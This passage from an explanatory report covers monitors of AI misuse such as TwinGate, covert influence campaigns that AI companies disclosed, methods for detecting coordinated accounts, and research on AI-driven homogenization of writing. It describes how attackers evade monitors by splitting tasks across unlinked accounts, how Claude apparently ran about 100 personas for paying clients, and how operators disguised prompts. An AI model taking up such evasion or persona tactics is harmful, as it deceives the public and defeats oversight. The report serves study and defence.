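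TwinGate is fast enough for a busy service. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and fewer than 1% took longer than 300 milliseconds. Memory is a tighter limit, because one processor could hold only about six million past requests, or roughly an hour of traffic at full speed. The researchers found that TwinGate remained accurate when they merged similar entries, leaving one for every four requests. The same memory would then cover about four hours, which is still far too short to connect an invoice template in March with a supplier list in April. A provider would need much more memory or would have to keep only selected requests.

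In live tests, an automated attacker succeeded in about 99% of tasks without TwinGate and about 9% with it. Attackers who knew exactly how TwinGate worked succeeded at most 18% of the time, and extra attempts did not help them much. TwinGate recorded their failed attempts, which made later requests for the same task easier to recognise.

A later experiment by Sun and colleagues, led by the same first author, was much less encouraging. They tested adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor, allowing each to wrongly block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions that the attacks needed and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Neither version stopped any harmful tasks. The 0.5% limit is well below the clustering monitor's published false-positive rates, which may explain part of the difference.

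The experiment was also close to a worst case. Harmless users requested every function that an attack needed, and the researchers varied which user's answer went to the attacker without changing anything visible to the monitors. The adapted clustering monitor recognised requests for those functions well, with an AUC of 0.97 against ordinary traffic. It could not identify which users would combine the answers, because the traffic contains no evidence of this when accounts have no detectable link.

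Real campaigns often leave more evidence than this. The hackers in the 2025 case produced an unusual volume of activity, and people testing the clustering monitor reused variations of their own attacks. How much these monitors would catch in practice depends on how many attackers leave such traces, and simulated tests can't measure that number.

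## Detecting coordinated influence campaigns

An influence campaign may be even harder to detect from its requests than a cyberattack, because none of them has to be dangerous or unusual. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in June 2026, operators who were probably in China had ChatGPT write short English comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Newspapers had covered the same costs and many Americans worry about them, so a careful reviewer would allow every comment. The campaign misled readers about who was speaking and how many people agreed. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds, and a set of probably fake accounts on X posted the comments.

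A polished article can also pass, because an editor checking its facts or a classifier scanning it for threats can't tell from the text whether the author exists. Sometimes the writers themselves don't know about the deception. *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, a news report from Singapore's CNA, describes a think tank secretly run from Russia. Its staff in Latin America, apparently in good faith, interviewed real experts and wrote original reports whose text would not reveal who paid for them.

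### What AI companies and social platforms can see

In a case OpenAI calls Fish Food, the evidence was split between OpenAI and X. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on X and Telegram. The main user produced seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on X, each under a different account.

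OpenAI's records showed one person requesting seven posts, but a charity's press officer might do the same to choose the best draft. X's records showed six accounts making similar points, as six like-minded strangers might. The evidence became strong only when investigators searched the internet for the generated text and matched the prompt to the accounts. On Telegram, they found four posts from one batch, two of which quoted the other two, so one ChatGPT user had created the appearance of a discussion between channels.

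An AI company can sometimes find a campaign before a platform can. Anthropic says it may see operators choosing targets and writing material before anything circulates, but loses sight of an operation once it goes live. Prompts also contain clues that finished posts don't. In several of OpenAI's cases, people wrote instructions in Chinese, Russian or Persian and asked for English text to publish under false identities. The language alone proves little, since an immigrant may also use another language to ask for help with a letter to an American newspaper.

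Operators' work reports can reveal much more, including activity the AI had no part in. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same person asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which seemed to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI used a hashtag named in the report to find matching posts on X and other sites. OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) describes people behind another Chinese operation using ChatGPT to draft internal performance reviews.

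Social media platforms have different evidence from AI companies, such as when accounts opened, when they post, whom they repost and sometimes where their managers are. One campaign, which OpenAI calls Trolling Stone, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Six Facebook pages in the campaign posed as Argentine news outlets, and all had opened within two days of each other. Four of them listed managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI could also see from its own records that the same network was producing both the articles and many of the comments beneath them.

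OpenAI and Anthropic may need outside tips to find a campaign, even if they pool what they know. Meta gave OpenAI the lead for a case called No Bell, in which a user placed articles on African news sites under the name of a scholar who doesn't seem to exist. Investigators at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes operators who use several AI models, so one campaign's prompts may be spread across rival companies.

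### How platforms look for coordinated accounts

Researchers usually look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, describe one such method, which earlier researchers applied to 11 million tweets about the UK's 2019 general election. It has five steps:

1. Choose which accounts to compare, in this case the most influential ones.
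2. List what each account did, such as which posts it reshared, and score how similar the lists are for every pair.
3. Build a network in which each account is a point and each similarity score is a connection.
4. Remove the weaker connections.
5. Look for tightly connected clusters and examine the accounts in them.

A common score is cosine similarity. If one account reshared a posts and another reshared b, with m in common, the score is m / √(ab). Two accounts that each reshared 20 posts, with 12 in common, would score 0.6.

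Whether 0.6 is suspicious depends on how similar the accounts would be by chance. If they picked at random from 1,000 posts, they would have 0.4 posts in common on average, and 12 would be practically impossible. But if both belong to supporters of the same party who each pick 20 at random from the 50 posts its politicians published that week, they would have eight in common on average, and 12 or more about 2% of the time. Among 1,000 such supporters, nearly 10,000 pairs would be at least that similar without any coordination.

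A cutoff can hide this problem. In a later study of the election tweets, researchers counted accounts as coordinated if their connections were among the strongest 1%. Some connections are always in the strongest 1%, so they would have found "coordinated" accounts even in an election with no such campaign.

For this reason, researchers distinguish coordinated behaviour, which means only that accounts act in unusually similar ways, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour. As Meta defines it, coordinated inauthentic behaviour also requires deception centred on fake accounts. Di Marco and colleagues could not tell from the election data which accounts were fake, so they describe the accounts only as coordinated.

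### Genuine supporters and reworded messages

Real activists coordinate openly. A union may send its members a sample message to post at noon, so hundreds of real people post matching text at the same time.

News can prompt people who have never been in contact to post at the same time, so a burst of messages isn't a reliable sign of coordination. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected more than a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel–Gaza and Israel–Iran conflicts. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the Iran–Israel war, the channels posted 10,201 messages about the conflicts, about ten times as many as on a typical day that summer. Speed isn't a reliable sign either. About one in ten forwards between these channels came within roughly two minutes of the original post.

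One remedy is to compare suspected accounts with those of people who care about the same subject. Di Marco and colleagues also used data on state-backed campaigns that a major platform had removed. For each campaign, the dataset includes ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags over the same period. A monitor could not separate the campaign from these accounts just by detecting enthusiasm for a cause.

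AI can also cause the opposite problem by making a campaign's messages look less alike. Most older detectors search for identical text, shared links or close timing. To test them, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a language model write campaigns and inserted these into the real Telegram data, so they knew which messages were fake. Each kind of detector failed when the campaigns lacked the pattern it searched for.

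A detector that compared meanings across languages did better. It found loud campaigns even when the wording or language differed from message to message, but it missed quiet ones. It also produced more false positives for some political perspectives than for others. A platform that acted automatically on the detector's flags would therefore restrict innocent channels on one side of a war more often than on the other.

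The researchers repeated the test on simulated Telegram traffic, in which AI agents imitated the real channels, and every detector failed. The simulated background was about 40 times more uniform in meaning than the real one, so the campaigns did not stand out. The simulation had matched the real channels' daily activity fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, which suggests that traffic can look realistic by one measure and still be useless for testing a detector. The same weakness could affect other monitors tested on AI-written background traffic.

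In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn that influence campaigns could use AI swarms, which are groups of AI-controlled personas with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Such personas would not need to copy one another's text, so the paper recommends looking for statistically unlikely coordination across accounts instead. This coordination may remain detectable, since Di Marco and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents acting without direct human control coordinate in patterns similar to those of real campaigns.

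The closest early case appears in Anthropic's 2025 report *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*. A commercial service used Claude to run about 100 social media personas for paying clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. People still chose the clients and goals, so the operation fell short of an independent swarm. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. In the report, Anthropic credited tools that summarise and group large numbers of conversations with helping its investigators.

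### What gave the 2026 campaigns away

In the data centre case, which OpenAI named Data Center Bandwagon, the operators wrote prompts in Chinese and hid their location. They also had ChatGPT edit reports on how to build lifelike accounts and avoid a platform's enforcement. OpenAI concluded from material like this that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It does not say which clue it noticed first. The reports were much stronger evidence than the comments about electricity, which anyone might have written.

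Investigators uncovered a Russian campaign by following its links. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the inquiry began with AI-generated social media posts. The people behind the posts wrote prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic signs of Russian. Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia.

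OpenAI checked 36 of the articles on the institute's website, which ChatGPT had not written, and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One paper on migration carried the name of an Australian professor who studies food chemistry. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light that a German or English writer would be unlikely to choose. A monitor that read only the promotional posts would have had none of this evidence.

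The secretly Russian think tank belonged to an operation that OpenAI named Dark Clark. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that someone using the invented name Mia Clark hired the researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The think tank published more than 60 articles. Its Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and those reports helped expose them.

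The operators reported, for example, that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* notes that a Peruvian outlet covered one of these events. A Polish news story about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning professed Bandera supporters from entering Poland. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, a Ukrainian news article, describes a similar deception of schools in Ecuador, where the education ministry publicly denied ordering the events.

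Investigators had to check the operators' reports because staff who want to impress their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. CNA reports that these operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. OpenAI compared the claims with news coverage and official statements, and could not confirm all of them.

The other operation that OpenAI disclosed in October, Bogus Bylines, placed articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran in real publications. Its operators wrote prompts in Persian and had ChatGPT check English drafts against a publication's submission rules, suggest edits and write a pitch to the editor. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 articles under seven invented names. That is an average of about eight articles per outlet, and an editor might not have known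 that the same people were writing for the others.

Trust made the articles harder to catch. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* describes one that reached the Port St. Joe Star through PeaceVoice, an organisation the newspaper had worked with for years, so the publisher didn't check the author's identity. Some false names appeared repeatedly in one outlet, which gave an editor a better chance of noticing. The Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count that KJZZ cites.

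Information from another company could also have helped. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one of the names, Michael Harrison, had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. A name that common is weak evidence by itself, but it could have given an editor a reason to ask for a phone call. A platform's public settings also showed that the accounts supporting at least one of the invented authors were based in Iran. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* notes that OpenAI still could not establish who ran the operation or whether Iran's government directed it.

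Anthropic's most recent cases include a campaign with no consistent political message to search for. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Investigators connected the sites by their shared hosting and by domain names registered within a ten-week period. On 11 September 2025, the sites also published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

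### The Breakout Scale

AI companies rate the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. A Category One campaign stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two campaign either uses several platforms without spreading beyond its own audience or spreads among several communities on one platform. A Category Three campaign reaches several communities on several platforms. In Category Four, mainstream media carry the content, and in Category Five, celebrities or politicians amplify it. A campaign reaches Category Six if it prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence.

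| Campaign | Reach that investigators found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | No meaningful spread beyond its own accounts | None given |
| French agency's news sites | 8,913 articles, most with little engagement | Two |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Likes, views and replies in single or double digits | Two |
| International Burke Institute | Few views per post; 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers on typical Telegram channels | Low Three |
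| Fish Food | Between 57 and more than 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High Three |
| Trolling Stone | Mostly single-digit engagement, but some articles on Argentine news sites | Low Four |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Four |
| Dark Clark | News stories and public comment by politicians in several countries | Five |

(The separate rating for the Bogus Bylines comments appears in Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.)

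Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted since it began publishing these reports. The rating means the campaign provoked politicians into responding. That is a serious result, but it doesn't show that many people changed their minds. If an official denial counts as a response, it could raise a campaign's rating while limiting the damage.

The scale measures how far content moves from one kind of audience to another, so a higher rating doesn't always mean more readers. Trolling Stone ranks above Fish Food because a few of its articles appeared on regional news sites, although its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. Rybar's main Telegram channel alone has about 1.4 million subscribers. Similarly, Hindustan Times reports that CNN found no major mainstream news organisation among the publishers of the Bogus Bylines articles, although some of the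 publishers had large audiences online.

### Why most campaigns reached few people

In the Fish Food batch, the most-viewed post came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the account's following mattered more than the use of AI. That seems right, although follower numbers may not explain the whole gap, because the larger account had about 725 times as many followers but at least 2,600 times as many views. The posts were also worded differently, and six posts are too few to separate the effect of wording from that of follower count.

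Other cases suggest that access to an audience matters more than the ability to write. Anthropic found that the operations with the widest genuine reach used state media, including radio and global television. For instance, a Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material for a radio station that broadcast it daily. According to KJZZ, OpenAI also found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts.

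View counts can mislead because operators can inflate them. One platform that Anthropic investigated managed about 1,000 fake accounts, mostly to influence Malaysian politics, and let its users set how many artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. In Bogus Bylines, the comments drew little response, and much of it came from the operation's own accounts.

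Even a high view count may not mean that a campaign had much influence. OpenAI (2025) examined a campaign that had returned after an earlier disruption. The campaign's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views, an average of 5,100 per video, but OpenAI found no evidence that people had reshared the videos or that news outlets had cited them.

Academic findings are more mixed. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had limited influence in the UK election. They counted the ordinary accounts that reshared a post directly from a coordinated one, then divided that number by the most that the same number of coordinated accounts could have achieved from the best possible positions. For example, if 30 ordinary accounts reshared the posts but 120 could have, the score would be 0.25.

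The results for the state-backed campaigns varied much more. The researchers simulated how a message might spread from each campaign's accounts. Each newly reached account had one chance to pass it to each of its neighbours. Several campaigns spread the message at least as well as an equal number of accounts from the best-connected part of the network.

That comparison is less informative when a campaign makes up much of the network. In the Spanish dataset, 140 of the 275 accounts belonged to the campaign. The measure counts the starting accounts as reached, so any 140 accounts would reach at least half the network before the message spread at all. In the Cuban dataset, only 422 of 11,512 accounts belonged to the campaign, so this problem is much smaller. Neither measure shows whether readers believed a message, which researchers have to test in separate persuasion experiments.

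### Companies reporting on their own cases

Most of what is known about these campaigns comes from the companies that caught them. OpenAI and Anthropic can report only the operations they found, and Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Careless operators are probably easier to catch, so a skilled operator with a large following might never appear in these reports. Anthropic also stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience, so the small reach of those campaigns may partly reflect early detection.

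Outsiders can check some of the claims. Anyone can search for a false byline, and several outlets confirmed to journalists that they had published the articles or were investigating them. But the prompts that connect those articles to people in Iran are in OpenAI's private records. CNA reports that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it banned in the October cases. None of these reports gives a false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how often investigators wrongly suspected genuine activists.

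The data centre case is more delicate because the comments criticised OpenAI's own industry. OpenAI depends on new data centres, and linking opposition to them with China could make sincere opponents look like foreign agents. The report does call the debate legitimate, and it says the campaign exploited existing concerns and doesn't appear to have shifted opinion. The headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) said the operation had achieved "basically nothing".

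A second case in the same report, Tech and Tariffs, involved criticism of OpenAI. Some accounts on X claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, which OpenAI says was false. ChatGPT didn't appear to have written these posts, so OpenAI relied on the accounts' behaviour. They had few or no followers, were created in late 2025, and repeatedly amplified accounts that posted the campaign's text. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same stranger's post within hours of each other. X appears to have suspended those accounts independently, which supports OpenAI's conclusion, but a company is poorly placed to judge alone whether its critics are real.

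The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* argues that AI companies should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies do, which would give researchers and journalists leads to investigate. Such reports would be more useful if they also included the number of groups that investigators suspected and then cleared, so that readers could judge how often monitors mistake legitimate groups, such as residents' associations, for foreign campaigns.

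## Measuring whether answers and writing are becoming more alike

People who have never been in contact can produce similar work if they all ask an AI assistant for help, so the unusual similarity between accounts that social platforms treat as a possible sign of coordination can also arise without it. Thousands of best men might open their wedding speeches with the same joke, and each speech might be better for it. Researchers use the term "homogenization" for a fall in the variety of answers, writing or decisions across a population.

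### Similar answers and similar people

Three claims about homogenization are easy to confuse. One model may give nearly the same answer each time someone asks it the same question, different models may give similar answers, and people who use models may produce more similar work. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others.

A model's answers can be repetitive without resembling another model's. One model might nearly always compare time to a river, while another nearly always compares it to a thief. These patterns don't show what people write, because a poet may reject both suggestions. People's writing could also become more alike even when a model offers varied ideas, for example if it corrects everybody's prose into the same style.

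Monoculture, the reliance of many people or institutions on the same or closely similar models, may cause homogenization. But a widely used model could still give varied answers.

### How to measure variety

One common measure is average pairwise similarity, the mean similarity score across all pairs of answers. The score is usually the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

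Another measure is the effective number of distinct answers. Researchers group the answers by idea, find each idea's share p of the total, and calculate

N = 1 / Σp².

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant what to give a retiring colleague. It suggests a framed team photograph to 90 of them and a different gift to each of the other ten. The sum of squared shares is 0.9² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.811, and the effective number of suggestions is the inverse, about 1.2. Although the assistant suggested eleven different gifts, and each may be a good choice, there is barely more variety than if everyone had received the same suggestion.

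Some researchers use a version based on entropy, which gives more weight to rare ideas. For the same gifts it comes to about 1.7, so effective numbers from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

A set of answers with one dominant idea and a few very different ones can have the same average similarity as a set of loosely similar answers. The effective number avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide which answers count as the same idea, such as whether a framed photograph and a photo album do. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a chosen context. For example, a set of texts can use a wide vocabulary and still convey a single meaning.

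### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users, then had 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

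Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept the similarity scores but question what they mean. In their own test of 15 mostly newer models, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the problem persisted in newer models.

The original study compared these scores with the similarity of answers to different questions, which is only about 0.11. But relevant answers to the same question share a subject, and usually vocabulary and format too. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted answers to the same question by idea, pairs with different ideas still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all same-question pairs in the original study.

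High scores were still two to three times as common as different ideas alone would produce, so some convergence remains, but it is much weaker than the comparison with unrelated answers suggested. In an October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

The two papers also differ on the original study's main example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5% of their own 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%. In the original researchers' data, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. Both sets had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

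Their effective number of metaphors was 6.2 by the entropy formula and would be about 3.6 by the formula used for the gifts. But 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and without those answers the entropy figure fell to 1.9. A list of options raises the effective number even if every user receives the same list, so researchers need to check whether the variety is between users or only within each answer.

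The evidence that different models resemble one another is harder to interpret. For each question, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. If no model's answers resembled another's, all 50 would come from one model. If the models were interchangeable, the 50 would come from about 22. Eight is well below 22, but nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 independent human writers.

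People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so human answers might cluster around that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of them, so they did not use the results. As more people write with AI, finding a human baseline will become harder.

### How alike answers should be

If a thousand people ask for the capital of Australia, they should all get the same answer. Measuring harmful convergence therefore requires estimating how often answers would agree anyway.

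Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much depends on that estimate. A simple baseline uses only the models' accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. Suppose, though, that half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model has a 60% chance on the rest. Both are still right 80% of the time overall, but they now match on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% in total. An analyst who ignored difficulty would find eight percentage points of excess agreement, even though the models' errors are independent among questions of the same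 difficulty.

Jo and colleagues tested this on 72 models that had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and on 451 models that had answered about 12,000. Accounting for question difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement that earlier methods found. For some pairs of models, the excess changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This correction can also hide real convergence, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model makes the same mistake, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement among those models almost disappeared. It returned as the researchers added other companies' models for comparison. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement. No baseline is neutral, so a study should state which one it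 uses and check whether its result holds under other reasonable ones.

For open-ended questions, people who work without AI provide a useful baseline. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, calculate the ratio

ρ = (1 − A) / (1 − H),

where A is the average similarity of a model's answers and H is the average similarity of human answers to the same task. If A is 0.7 and H is 0.6, then ρ is 0.75, meaning that the model's answers have three-quarters as much variety as people's.

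Azad and Baten compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with people on three tasks. The human work consisted of 87 short stories, 3,047 unusual uses for everyday objects and 659 slogans for a smartphone. All three models had ratios below 1 on every task. This result is stronger evidence of sameness than the original "Hivemind" comparison because it accounts for how much people repeat one another.

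Even a small excess can matter when many people use the same model. Azad and Baten estimate the chance that a user's idea overlaps with at least one of X other users' ideas, beyond ordinary human overlap, as 1 − exp(−Xd), where d is the amount by which A exceeds H. If d is 0.01, the chance is about 10% with ten other users and about 95% with 300. The estimate assumes that overlaps are independent.

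Other studies also find that people's work varies more than that of models. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) measured diversity at 0.53 for stories that people repeatedly revised and 0.19 for stories that an AI repeatedly revised. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much collective diversity as GPT-4's. The paper presents this as evidence about AI-assisted work, but Moon, Green and Kushlev compared the human essays with essays that GPT-4 wrote on its own.

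### Where models get their preferences

Developers train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and, later, to give answers that score well. Many researchers have blamed the fine-tuning for making answers alike.

Reward models, which developers often use to score answers during training, may make an assistant's answers more alike. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models matched human judgements less well when people considered the answers about equally good. If a reward model prefers one of several equally good answers, training can teach the assistant to give only that one.

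In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) checked four models after each stage of fine-tuning and found that answers were already very similar after the first stage, instruction tuning. Later stages added only a little similarity. They used the same kind of similarity score as the "Hivemind" study, so the absolute values are hard to interpret, but the comparison between stages is still useful.

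They then fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated subjects. The model used some metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt and language more often than others, although none of the training examples contained them. Adding one example of the most common metaphor for each topic raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect. The model learned implausible metaphors for time only when the training data contained five to seven copies of the example.

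Base models showed similar preferences without any fine-tuning. Llama's metaphors for time varied when Fortier and colleagues gave it a plain opening, but 87% compared time to a river when they added "Sure! Happy to help". Two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their metaphors. Each model was therefore highly repetitive, but they did not all repeat the same metaphor.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reveals and strengthens preferences from the first stage of training. This is consistent with research cited by Rios-Sialer showing that fine-tuned models produce less varied output than their base models. But Fortier and colleagues tested metaphors on only five topics, mainly in small models, and did not examine the original training text. Their experiments don't show where an assistant's preferences about investments or medical care come from.

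### Whether people become more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment on people's own writing. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. They randomly assigned writers to get no AI help, the option to request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or the option to request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

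| | One AI idea available | Up to five AI ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Change in novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Change in usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Rise in similarity, as a share of the range among unaided stories | 10.7% | 8.9% |

Less creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained little. Similarity rose only slightly, by less than one point on a 100-point scale. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using AI but the group produces a narrower set of stories.

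Other experiments also suggest that AI makes writing and ideas more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a study by Padmakumar and He in which writing with a model made argumentative essays less diverse. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI made people's writing more alike and could also change the views they expressed. The most extreme figure comes from a toy-design task described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of people's.

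The effect on variety depends on how people use the assistant. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of eight creative tasks under several arrangements (*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, 2026). When all AI users had the same model, variety generally fell and quality rose as more people adopted it. Both changes were largest when people copied the AI's answer. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, variety was slightly below the unaided level for stories and above it for scientific hypotheses.

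Nguyen and colleagues calculated variety at different levels of adoption by mixing assisted and unaided work. If a share x of people use the assistant, the average difference between two pieces of work is

D(x) = (1 − x)²U + 2x(1 − x)M + x²S,

where U is the average difference between two unaided pieces, S is the difference between two assisted pieces, and M is the difference between one of each. Suppose U is 0.6, S is 0.3 and M is 0.7. Variety rises from 0.60 to 0.62 when 20% of people adopt the assistant, then falls to about 0.58 at 50% and 0.30 at 100%. An early study could therefore find that AI increases variety, even though wider use would greatly reduce it.

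The calculation assumes that adoption doesn't change how each group works, but real users choose whether to adopt AI and can influence people who don't use it. Nguyen and colleagues also had people work through fixed steps instead of having an ordinary conversation.

Studies of published writing avoid some of these limits, but they make the cause harder to identify. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of researchers' native languages in their English abstracts have weakened since language models became common. The traces weakened further when one model rewrote every abstract, but the paper treats this as an upper limit because real authors use AI more selectively. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* summarises an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI made style more uniform but left the core content the same.

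*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that stylistic variety is also falling on Reddit and in scientific journals. A comparison over time can't rule out causes other than language models, such as a change in who publishes. Some losses of variety also aren't harmful. A Polish chemist, for example, may be glad that reviewers no longer notice traces of Polish in an English paper.

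### A model of authors who learn from an assistant

People may also absorb an assistant's style and keep it when they write alone. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study this possibility mathematically. They represent an author's style as a set of frequencies, such as how often the author uses particular words or sentence structures. Each author has a preferred style r, the assistant has a style q, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures the pressure to conform. In every round, the author's style moves part of the way towards

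(1 − λ)r + λq.

If the assistant never changes, the author eventually settles at that mixture. When all authors have the same λ, the difference between any two authors' writing styles shrinks to 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. At a λ of 0.8, a fifth of the difference remains.

An assistant may instead learn from what authors write. If all authors share one assistant, its style moves towards theirs, but they end up as close together as they would with an assistant that doesn't learn. If each author has a personal version, ρ measures how much that version learns from its own author rather than from the whole population. The remaining difference between authors is then (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ).

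| Assistant | Difference between authors that remains when λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | 20% |
| Shared and retrained on everyone's writing | 20% |
| Personalised, ρ = 2/3 | 43% |
| Fully personalised, ρ = 1 | 100% |

In simulations with 100 authors who differed in how strongly they conformed, increasing ρ from 0 to 1 raised measured diversity from 0.057 to 0.171. Retraining a shared assistant on everyone's writing made these authors somewhat more alike than a fixed assistant did.

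Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much authors would choose to conform. Let b be the reward for writing in the standard style, c the penalty for abandoning one's own style, and θ the value of standing out. If b is 3 and c and θ are both 1, each author would choose a degree of conformity, λ, of 2/3, although the group would be better off at 1/2. Authors conform too much because they ignore how their distinct style helps others stand out. At 1/2, their writing would have 2.25 times as much variety as at 2/3. If nobody values standing out, θ is 0 and the group loses nothing from these individual choices, so convergence simply makes writing easier to read.

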